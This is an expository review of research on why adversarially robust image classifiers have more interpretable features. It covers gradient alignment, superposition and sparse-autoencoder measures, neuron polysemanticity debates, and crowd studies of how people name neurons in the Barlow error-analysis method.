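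The networks used for error analysis mostly have an $\ell_2$ limit, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The theorem therefore predicts small gradients for them but not sparse ones, since (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same $\ell_2$ norm. Consistent with this, when Lunk and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 against $\ell_2$ attacks, sparsity barely changed and even fell slightly as the limit grew. Sparsity therefore can't be what makes the $\ell_2$ networks' features recognisable. It wouldn't be enough on its own anyway, because a few bright pixels scattered at random are sparse but don't look like anything.

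The theorem also concerns two classes, an attack limit that approaches zero, and an objective that matches ordinary adversarial training only for particular losses. This setting is very different from a 50-layer network with 1,000 classes and an attack limit of 3.

### Changes that lead to other plausible images

Another explanation starts from the fact that almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* treats natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all pixel grids. Some small changes to a photo, such as slightly widening a bird's beak, stay on the surface and give another plausible image, but most leave it and just add noise.

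Let $u$ be a small random change, $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of it that leaves the surface, and $\nabla_{\text{on}} f$ the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. As the random changes become very small,

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ (f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2 \right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[ (f(x + u) - f(x))^2 \right]}$$

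The left side is the share of the gradient that points off the surface, and the right side is the share of the network's sensitivity that comes from moving off the surface. If a network's output barely changes when an image moves off the surface, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the surface, and a short step in the direction of the gradient gives another plausible image.

This equation follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient. The substantial claim is that robust training makes networks react less to changes off the surface than to changes along it. This is a little surprising, because adversarial training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. The proposed reason is that the training photos all lie on the surface, so a network needs to react to differences along it to get the labels right. The ordinary loss doesn't reward sensitivity to changes that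 leave the surface, so the robustness penalty can remove that sensitivity without raising the ordinary loss. The paper supports this argument with experiments but does not fully prove it.

Each CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 pixel values, and the experiments used an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) to estimate 128 directions along the surface at each photo. With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. Stronger robust training reduced off-surface sensitivity and left on-surface sensitivity about the same. Even stronger training reduced on-surface sensitivity too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. This explains why gradients look more natural as robust training increases, then less natural. The stripes and texture example is similar, since a limit above 5.02 would leave no positive margin even for the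 stripes.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced attacks with random noise or with a direct penalty on the gradient. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, however, found no benefit from training on random changes of the same size as their adversarial ones, probably because random noise has to be much larger to have a comparable effect. A random change of length 3 moves a 224-by-224 photo only about 0.008 along any particular direction, while an attacker can move it the full 3 along the worst one.

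The reverse also seems to be true. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look natural to people, and the classifiers became more robust to attacks.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* separates the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the label, from distractors, which carry none. It proves that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely on the signal. In a test on handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added above or below, a robust network was relatively much less sensitive to noise on the letter than a standard network.

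Robust networks can use the background as well as the object. Anything that helps to predict the label counts as signal, and according to the paper, the background often does in a large, varied collection. If most albatross photos show water, then water is part of the signal for "albatross". Robust training gives a network no particular reason to drop such an attribute, so the network's features can still help identify spurious attributes.

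### Gradients and decision boundaries

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) examines the decision boundary, where a network switches from one label to another. ("Normal" in the title means perpendicular.) A linear classifier's gradient is perpendicular to this boundary everywhere, so it shows exactly what separates the classes. A ReLU network, however, consists of many linear pieces. If the boundary nearest to a photo lies in a different piece, the photo's gradient may be perpendicular to a boundary that doesn't exist anywhere nearby, and the saliency map will then be a poor guide to what would change the label.

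Robust networks tend to have gradients that change slowly as the input changes. Wang and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, it differs from the perpendicular to the boundary by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to the boundary. They compared the gradient at each of 1,500 ImageNet photos with the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. The average difference was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.41 for the robust one with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3. For robust networks with $\ell_\infty$ limits of 4/255 and 8/255, it was 2.25 and 1.61.

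Some of the improvement may come from robust networks having shorter gradients rather than from better alignment. Two gradients of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so a figure of 8.48 partly reflects the length of the standard network's gradients.

Wang and colleagues also used the idea to improve saliency maps for standard networks. Integrated gradients, an existing method, averages the gradient along a path from a fixed starting image, such as a black one, to the photo. They started the path at the nearest boundary point instead. With this change, the share of the map's total score inside a box around the object rose from 0.50 to 0.54 in the standard network and from 0.65 to 0.74 in the robust network.

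### Where the explanations disagree

According to the boundary account, a standard network's noisy saliency map is partly a measurement problem, which a better method can reduce. Ilyas and colleagues think the noise is largely real, because the network uses patterns that people can't see. They warn that cleaning up its pictures with a regulariser hides patterns that affect its answers. The saliency results are consistent with both views, but the better method closed only a small part of the gap between the standard and robust networks. If Ilyas and colleagues are mostly right, some of a standard network's errors will involve patterns that no list of nameable attributes can capture.

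Explanations also differ on what robust training removes. If it removed only sensitivity to changes that leave the surface of natural images, accuracy should fall only slightly. The robust ResNet-50 loses over 18 points, which fits better with the removal of useful non-robust features. But the two explanations may partly describe the same patterns. An autoencoder with 128 dimensions probably can't reproduce a very faint texture, so the texture could count as off the surface in the CIFAR-10 experiment even if it helps to predict the label.

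The accounts also differ on the choice of norm. The sparsity argument applies only to $\ell_\infty$ networks, while Wang and colleagues found the closest match to nearby boundaries in the $\ell_2$ network. They suggest this is because the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. Neither study tested whether people recognise features from one kind of network more easily than features from the other.

Most of this work concerns the scores for whole classes, and Wang and colleagues say explicitly that their analysis doesn't extend to feature visualisation. A class score is a weighted sum of neural features, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients:

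$$\nabla s_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij} \nabla R_j(x)$$

The sum can look like a bird even if many of its 2,048 terms don't look like anything recognisable. Even a neuron whose gradient adds something recognisable to one photo may respond to several unrelated things in other photos.

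## Does each robust neuron stand for fewer things?

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example, which Anthropic (2023) cites, is a neuron in Inception-V1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron would complicate error analysis. If a classifier fails unusually often when the neuron is highly active, it could be failing on the cat photos, the car photos or both, and an analyst who names the neuron "cat face" may warn users about the wrong photos. A clear visualization of the neuron doesn't solve this, because gradient ascent may only ever produce images of cats.

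Some researchers think adversarial training makes features visible and also reduces this mixing. Their argument depends on a theory of why neurons mix things.

### Superposition and interference

The theory holds that networks store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's activations and need not line up with any one neuron. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write a layer's activations as

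$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i f_i + b$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. If $k$ is larger than $n$, some directions must overlap, and feature $i$ then produces a false reading on feature $j$ of size

$$a_i \langle f_i, f_j \rangle$$

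The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions of length 1. This false reading is called interference.

Two neurons can store five features if the features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. When one feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a ReLU sets all four of these to zero. This works well if only one feature is present at a time. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at strength 1, the absent feature reads 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction, so the network detects a feature that isn't there.

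Any one photo contains few of the things a network can recognise, so features that interfere with each other rarely appear together and superposition does little harm. But an attacker can deliberately search for combinations that do interfere. Superposition also makes the neurons polysemantic. For example, if one of the five directions lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation rises with three different features.

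### A toy model with 100 features

Gorton and Lewis tested the link with attacks in a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Its input $x$ is a list of 100 numbers, each of which counts as one feature. The network squeezes them into 20 hidden units and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training makes $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and its length is about 1 if the network stores that feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of all the squared weights therefore roughly counts the stored features, and dividing by the number of hidden units gives the features per dimension:

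$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20}$$

A value above 1 means the network is using superposition. The experimenter controls the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature is absent from the data, since networks store more features when each is absent more often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks across a range of sparsity levels and attacked each with changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. The exception was a dip in vulnerability where networks stored features in opposite pairs, which lets the ReLU remove the interference within each pair.

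A short calculation shows why crowding helps the attacker. A change $\delta$ to the input shifts the reading of feature $j$, before the ReLU, by $\sum_i \langle f_i, f_j \rangle \delta_i$. With an $\ell_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i \langle f_i, f_j \rangle^2}$$

If the stored features are all at right angles, the attacker can shift the reading by $\varepsilon$. If 100 directions of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the sum is 5, and the attacker can shift the reading by $2.24\varepsilon$.

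Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment. They trained new toy networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. When they compared one robust network with a non-robust one in detail, the mean interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust network. Attacked inputs also activated many interfering features there, while in the robust network they activated mostly the same few features as ordinary inputs. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

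### Sparse autoencoders on a real network

A real network doesn't come with a list of its features, so nobody can count them this way. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. It computes a strength $z_i$ for each entry and adds up the corresponding directions $d_i$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad h' = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

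The autoencoder is trained to make $h'$ close to $h$ while using few entries. One common version penalizes the sum of the strengths, and another keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. For the layer with five features in two neurons, an ideal autoencoder would learn five entries, so an analyst could read off which feature was present instead of having to interpret two mixed activations. Gorton (2024) applied autoencoders to the early layers of Inception-V1 and found that at least some previously uninterpretable neurons helped represent interpretable features.

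Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on activations from the ImageNet ResNet-18s of Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, which have $\ell_2$ limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active entries (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. These activations were the outputs of each network's four main stages. A ResNet averages the last stage's outputs over all positions in the image to get its penultimate features, so that stage is close to the layer that matters for error analysis.

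The reasoning is that a layer with more superposition has more features to model and more of them active at once, so an autoencoder with a fixed number of entries leaves more out. But reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Suppose a layer of 512 neurons stored 5,000 features but never had more than ten active at a time. An autoencoder with 16 entries could reconstruct it very well despite the heavy superposition. The same autoencoder would do badly on a layer with no superposition, where each of 512 features had its own neuron, if 100 of them were active for every photo.

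Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would lower the error, and they rescaled the activations to limit the effect of differences in their statistics. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features share neurons.

They also found that attacking the images activated more dictionary entries. At the last stage, the average number of active entries rose from 126 to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a single-step one. Interference would be expected to cause this increase, though an autoencoder trained on ordinary photos might also need more entries for any sufficiently strange image.

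### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer with a different measure. They also start from a sparse autoencoder, but look at how evenly a layer uses the dictionary. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total activation, summed over many images, that belongs to entry $i$. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

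$$F = \exp\left( -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \right)$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one entry has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.18. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models whose true structure is known, this measure correlated with the reference values at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues applied it to networks with and without adversarial training. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and varied both the number of classes and the size of the network. If adversarial training always reduced superposition, the count should have fallen everywhere. Instead, it rose in some networks and fell in others:

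- With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, up to double in some cases. With ten classes, it tended to reduce the number, by up to 60%.
- Single-layer networks with only 8 units or filters lost features however simple the task. Those with 512 units or 64 filters gained them, even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, the middle layers stayed about the same, and the deep layers grew up to fourfold. In a version a quarter as wide, the growth in the deep layers disappeared.

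Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, a network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task already strains the network's capacity, so it must drop some features. The pattern has exceptions, such as a three-class task where weak adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it. Bereska and colleagues don't explain this result.

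The measure also depends on the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty throughout, and a fixed penalty suppresses small activations more than large ones. If adversarial training changes the overall size of a layer's activations, the count could change even if the features stayed the same. Gorton and Lewis rescaled their activations first, but Bereska and colleagues don't mention doing so. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count only to compare networks, because a larger dictionary can split one feature into several and inflate the total.

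### Which regime fits an ImageNet network?

Depth alone suggests that the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 should gain features, since the deep layers of the CIFAR-10 network gained the most. The difficulty of the task suggests that it may not. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, some of them hard to tell apart, but a ResNet-50's penultimate layer has only four times as many neurons as an ordinary ResNet-18's. The ImageNet network is therefore narrow relative to its task, and the deep layers of narrow networks did not show this gain.

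Scarcity therefore seems the better guess, and the lower reconstruction errors on ImageNet fit it, as far as that proxy can be trusted. It is still a guess, because Bereska and colleagues didn't test an ImageNet network and don't state which norm limits their attacks. Running their count on the public robust networks would be a fairly easy way to check.

### Fewer features can still share a neuron

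Even if we knew the number of features, we wouldn't know what each neuron stands for. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is one possible explanation for a neuron responding to unrelated things. A layer can have such neurons without any superposition. For example, two features could be stored in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet the first neuron responds equally to both.

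Bereska and colleagues found evidence of a similar gap in their study of dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons. Earlier work found that dropout makes each neuron respond to more features, because a feature has to be spread over several neurons to survive. But in their small networks, dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. So a layer's feature count can fall while its neurons become harder to label.

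An analyst who uses a robust network's neurons directly, with no autoencoder, needs the features to line up with the neurons. The ReLU makes this somewhat more likely because it acts on each neuron separately. Neither features per dimension nor the entropy count measures this alignment.

Bereska and colleagues also point out that if robust networks were readable only because they had fewer features, adversarial training should reduce the number of features everywhere. They suggest that it may instead replace features people can't interpret with ones they can. Such a replacement would fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which robust training discards patterns people can't see, and it wouldn't require the number of features to fall.

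### Which features does adversarial training drop?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect the two accounts directly. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, fewer features remain to share the same neurons, so superposition falls as a side effect.

Elimadi used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and first confirmed that adversarial training lowered superposition at four levels of sparsity. Elimadi then made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6.0, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels. The network with standard training dropped none at the two higher levels of sparsity.

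The match is perfect, but the set-up makes it fairly easy to get. Elimadi chose the 6.0 and 0.2 by hand and notes that the results can be sensitive to their ratio. The attack could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length, which the strong features almost entirely determine. With the published settings, this limit is between about 0.9 and 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore be several times larger than any weak feature, so storing one would bring little benefit.

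The experiment shows that a network under attack can discard weak features that a standard network would keep. It doesn't show that the non-robust features of real photos are like these weak features. Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features by how well they predict a label, and the toy model has no labels. Elimadi accepts that the strong and weak features are only an approximation, and proposes testing the idea on real networks with autoencoders.

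Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept. This result is harder to use, because the formula given for interference compares the 20 hidden units with one another, not the 100 features.

### Are simpler activations easier to explain?

A second paper, Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), studies a real network, GPT-2 Small, which is a language model from 2019 and doesn't handle images. Elimadi trained two copies of it further on the same text, one with attacks on the numbers that represent each word and one without. Both could still complete a sentence with the correct one of two names more than 99% of the time.

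An autoencoder reconstructed the robust version's activations with 2.65% less error than the standard version's. On the name task, 1,196 dictionary entries were active in the robust version, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard one. More robust versions were also simpler by a measure that needs no autoencoder. The variance of their activations fell more steeply from the most important direction to the least.

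This rules out the autoencoders' training as the only source of the simplicity. It doesn't establish that superposition decreased, because a steeper fall means that the activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which is the alternative explanation for the low reconstruction errors in the robust ResNet-18s.

Elimadi then asked whether simpler activations made the model's behaviour easier to trace. The test looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces its performance on a task by itself. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, and the number needed depended on how closely the circuit had to match the whole network:

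| Share of the performance reproduced | Connections needed, standard | Connections needed, robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust version's circuit was much smaller only when the match had to be close. Elimadi doesn't regard anything below 85% as a proper circuit, and at 85% or above the robust version's circuit was no larger. The result held for three other robust versions and for a pair trained on different text. But an analyst who had seen only the autoencoder results would have expected the robust version to be simpler at every level.

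### Are standard networks really so mixed?

All of this assumes that standard networks have badly mixed neurons. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that in October 2026. Cammarata had helped develop the superposition account while at OpenAI, but *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the early evidence for it was misread.

Some of the evidence comes from image classifiers with no adversarial training. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception-V1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a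 larger one had several for different kinds. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to a Newsroom America news report (2026).

Inception-V1 was an unusual network to generalise from. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* notes that it came before batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks much easier to train well. Engstrom and colleagues cited the penultimate layer of this network, also called GoogLeNet, as an example of how hard standard networks are to interpret, but that example now looks weaker.

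Their comparison doesn't depend on it, because they used a standard ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation, and its neurons still produced unrecognisable images. Both findings could be right, because a neuron that responds to only one nameable thing in ordinary photos might also respond to a pattern people can't see.

Older evidence from another image classifier goes against Cammarata. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, with the principal components of its activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network and were easier to interpret. But AlexNet also predates batch normalisation, so Cammarata could explain AlexNet in the same way as Inception-V1.

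The rest of the evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The figure, Cammarata warns, depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the news report quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

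A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested the claim more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, although some were polysemantic. Descriptions were most accurate for strong activations, which also had most of the influence on the model's output. If the same is true of image classifiers, a neuron's name should be more reliable for photos that activate it strongly than for photos in the middle of its range, where an error analysis may have to set the cutoff between groups of photos.

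In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic also studied language models, but looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so its output is easy to describe even though its inputs have little in common.

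A neuron like that would cause problems for an error analysis, because the analysis sorts photos by what activates the neuron. The name "cat face" would be misleading for a neuron that responded to cats in some photos and cars in others, even if no photo contained both. The 1% figure in the Anthropic result is therefore less reassuring for this purpose than it seems.

Researchers have also studied how many neurons matter at a time in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as autoencoder entries. In a reply to Cammarata, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model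 needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A large model therefore takes more work to explain, even if every neuron in it has one clear job.

The result for the retrained Inception-V1 matters most for image classifiers. If other well-designed standard networks are as readable, an analyst may be able to name the neurons of the model being studied instead of using those of a much less accurate robust network.

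## How are the neurons visualised and named?

Whichever network the neurons come from, someone has to find out what each one responds to. A robust ResNet-50 turns a photo into 2,048 numbers, and nothing in the list indicates that number 1456 relates to buckles. Singla, Nushi and colleagues developed a procedure for interpreting neurons as part of Barlow, the error-analysis method they presented in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. People look at three views of a neuron and describe what the views have in common.

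### Three views of a neuron

The analyst first runs every photo in a set through the robust network, with its weights fixed, and records the activations of the penultimate layer. For an ImageNet class with 1,300 training photos, this gives a table with 1,300 rows, one per photo, and 2,048 columns, one per neuron. Sorting by a column puts the images that activate that neuron most at the top, and Barlow displays the first six.

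These are real photos, but each contains many things. In one example from Singla, Nushi and colleagues, the top photos would fit a neuron that responds to sky, to water or to the ground. Adding more photos doesn't help if the candidates nearly always appear together.

A heatmap narrows the choice by showing where in each photo the neuron is active. Before its penultimate layer, a ResNet-50 divides a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and computes an activation $A_j(u,v)$ for neuron $j$ in each cell. The neural feature is the average over the grid:

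$$R_j(x) = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{u=1}^{7} \sum_{v=1}^{7} A_j(u,v)$$

Singla, Nushi and colleagues make the heatmap from the grid of values before averaging. They rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, enlarge the grid to the size of the photo and overlay it in colour. In the example with sky, water and ground, the highlighted areas fall on the ground.

The grid also contains information that the average loses. An activation of 49 in one cell and 0 everywhere else gives a neural feature of 1, and so does an activation of 1 in every cell, but the heatmap distinguishes the two. Because each grid is rescaled separately, however, a photo that barely activates the neuron can get as vivid a heatmap as a photo that activates it strongly. The heatmap is also coarse, since each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

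The heatmaps for a neuron sometimes highlight different features in different photos. For a neuron whose top photos show monkeys, they highlight the body in one photo, the tail in another and the face in a third. To work out which features the neuron responds to, Singla, Nushi and colleagues use a feature attack, the direct maximisation introduced by Engstrom and colleagues. Starting from one of the top photos, they take 500 steps of size 1 in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. They limit the total change to 500, but measured as an $\ell_2$ distance, this limit is too large to have any effect, as is the one in Engstrom and colleagues' reconstructions. In the monkey photos, the attack exaggerates the limbs and tails, so they conclude that the neuron responds to those.

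This conclusion is less certain than the one about the ground, because the exaggerated limbs and tails appear on a green background that may also contribute to the activation. Optimised images can be misleading too, as Geirhos and colleagues showed.

The feature attack is the only view that needs a robust network, since photos and heatmaps are available for a standard ResNet-50 as well.

### From views to names

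Someone then has to name the features based on these views. In the appendix to the Barlow paper, Singla, Nushi and colleagues list names for the features that best separated errors from correct answers in 44 groups of images. Many of the names describe plain visual attributes, such as "buckle" for purses, "handle" for pitchers and "water" for maillots (one-piece swimsuits). "Face close up", for tiger cats, describes how the photographer framed the picture.

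Other names would be less useful to an engineer. "Horizontal edges" (for milk cans) and "round patches" (for gas masks) could apply to thousands of unrelated photos. "Pinkish animal" (for hogs) nearly restates the label. The feature for the titi, a small monkey, is named "brown color, green background", which combines the animal's color with the color of its surroundings, though an analyst would want to keep the two apart.

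Neuron 404 appeared for both French bulldogs and boxers and was named "dog nose" both times. This gives some support for the name, although the two breeds have similar faces. A name based on photos of one class can be too narrow. For example, if a neuron responds to both buckles and door hinges, sorting only the purse photos would show the buckles but not the hinges. The name "buckle" would be adequate for analysing errors on purses, but anyone who reused it for another class would have to check it again.

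### The crowd study

Researchers' names for their own features are weak evidence that anyone else could name them, so Singla, Nushi and colleagues showed their visualisations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

They grouped ImageNet photos in two ways, by true label and by the label that the robust ResNet-50 predicted. For each grouping, they took the 20 classes with the highest error rates, 20 from the middle and the 20 with the lowest. In each of these 120 groups, they selected the ten features most closely associated with the robust network's errors, which made 1,200 visualisations. Five workers judged each one, apart from 29 that only four judged, so there were 5,971 answers from 312 workers.

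Each worker saw the most activating images, the heatmaps and the feature attacks together. They described the feature in up to three words and again in up to 15, rated how easy it was to understand and how confident they were, and chose the most useful view. They earned 50 cents a task, or about $12 an hour, which implies about two and a half minutes per visualisation.

For more than 800 of the 1,200 features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3. The answers about the most useful view were as follows:

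| Most useful view | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Heatmaps | 43.18% |
| Feature attacks | 17.67% |
| Both | 32.14% |
| Neither | about 7% |

Heatmaps were thus useful in about three quarters of answers and feature attacks in about half. "Neither" won the majority vote for only 11 features (0.92%). Singla, Nushi and colleagues expect engineers to do better than these workers, who don't normally look at such pictures.

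The published shares add up to 100% without a category for the plain photos, so some workers who answered "neither" may have found the photos sufficient. Workers also saw all three views at once, so their answers show which views they preferred, not how much each view improved their descriptions. Nobody checked the descriptions against the neuron's response to other photos, so a confident worker could still be wrong.

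The study also had no comparison group, since every visualisation came from the robust network. It supports the conclusion that people can describe many robust features with some confidence, but it did not test whether they would find a standard network's features harder to describe. A standard network's most activating images and heatmaps might have earned similar ratings.

### How far workers agreed

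If a feature has a clear meaning, different people should describe it in similar words. Singla, Nushi and colleagues measured this with Word2Vec, which represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors for the words in each description, then computed the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of workers. A score of 1 means the two averages point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the descriptions have little in common.

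They published scores for five visualisations that workers found easy to describe and five that they found difficult. Some of these are below, with the workers' short descriptions.

| Group | Workers' rating | Short descriptions | Similarity, short | Similarity, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenhouse | Easy | plant; colorful flowers; leafy greens; bunch of plants; plant | 0.41 | 0.54 |
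| Malinois (a dog breed) | Easy | black fur; canid eyes; facial fur; black and white; head region | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Garden spider | Easy | branching forms; shoes; body of creature; exotic arachnid; black color | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Scuba diver | Easy | tube or human; glowing faces; black; monkey-like; square face | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Pole | Difficult | long wooden beam; cube shapes; cells; rainbow hued circle; long pillars | 0.26 | 0.47 |
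| Hermit crab | Difficult | creature body; shells; protruded or snug-fitting; video game; hard shell | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The workers who described the greenhouse evidently saw the same thing. Each description of the malinois could fit a dark-faced dog, but an analyst would still have to choose between fur, eyes and colour. The workers who described the garden spider and the scuba diver hardly agreed, though they found the task easy.

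Across all ten examples, ease and agreement were barely related. The long descriptions averaged 0.42 for both easy and difficult features, while the short ones averaged 0.24 for easy features and 0.21 for difficult ones. The scuba diver's score of zero looks like an error in the calculation, because "glowing faces" and "square face" contain closely related words. Without it, the average for short descriptions of easy features rises to 0.30. Ten chosen examples can't settle the matter, but they are a reason not to treat a high ease rating as evidence that a feature has one obvious name.

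Singla, Nushi and colleagues report that agreement was higher for longer descriptions and for images with few, prominent objects. The effect of length may be partly an artefact, since averaging over more words tends to make any two descriptions more similar. Singla and colleagues give no baseline, such as the similarity between descriptions of two different features, so it is hard to know how good a score of 0.42 is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends measuring agreement with a statistic like Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Using kappa would have required the workers to choose from a fixed list of names.

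In a smaller study, Singla, Nushi and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft to describe the features in two groups of images each. The first group came from five that crowd workers had rated easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random. Ten practitioners could describe the features in both groups, and the other four in only one. Some of those four were looking at a feature that combined two or more things, such as sky and wires. Others couldn't see how a photo's appearance related to its activation value, perhaps partly because the value is averaged over the grid, so a faint response across the whole photo can produce the same value as a strong one in a corner.

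One practitioner noticed that the network seemed to use the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. So at least some neurons in the robust network's penultimate layer look polysemantic to the people who would name them.

### Robust and standard neurons compared

A stricter test of a visualisation is whether it helps people predict what the network will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

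$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a test of this kind on nine vision models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit (a neuron or a channel, which is one neuron's grid of activations) and nine that activated it least. They also saw two new photos, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the photo with the high activation. Guessing would be right half the time. The 18 reference images were photos in one version of the task and optimised images in the other.

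The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units in each model, with 30 participants per unit. They included practice trials and attention checks, and kept 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses.

With photos as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and the researchers considered none of them large enough to matter in practice. They had planned the experiment around a difference of ten percentage points.

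With optimised images as references, participants did substantially and significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did significantly better on the robust network than on every other model tested this way except GoogLeNet. Photos were still far more helpful than optimised images, even for the robust network.

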